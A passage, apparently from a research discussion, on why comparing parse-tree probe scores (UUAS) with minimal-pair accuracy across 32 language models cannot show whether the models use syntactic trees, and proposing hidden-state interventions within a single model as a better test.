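For the overall comparison, the two scores differ even more. UUAS covers the whole tree, while a minimal pair usually depends on one or two edges. Vigneaux and colleagues found differences between relations, so two models with the same UUAS may differ on the relation that a test requires. Many pairs also depend on knowledge of particular words, such as irregular verb forms, which no tree contains.

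A correlation between UUAS and accuracy across models would not settle whether the models use their trees. Suppose all 32 models relied on equally accurate trees and differed only in how well they had learned the vocabulary. Accuracy would vary while UUAS stayed the same, so the two would not correlate, even though removing the trees would harm every model. Conversely, training on more text could raise both scores in models that never use the trees to predict words.

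Agarwal and colleagues say that they made no interventions and that their mostly negative results left no correlation whose cause they could investigate. But interventions within a single model can be worthwhile even without a correlation between models. The difficult suites would be good for testing this. A researcher could shift the hidden states before the verb to make *vase* the subject instead of *prints*, then check whether the model preferred *aggravates*.
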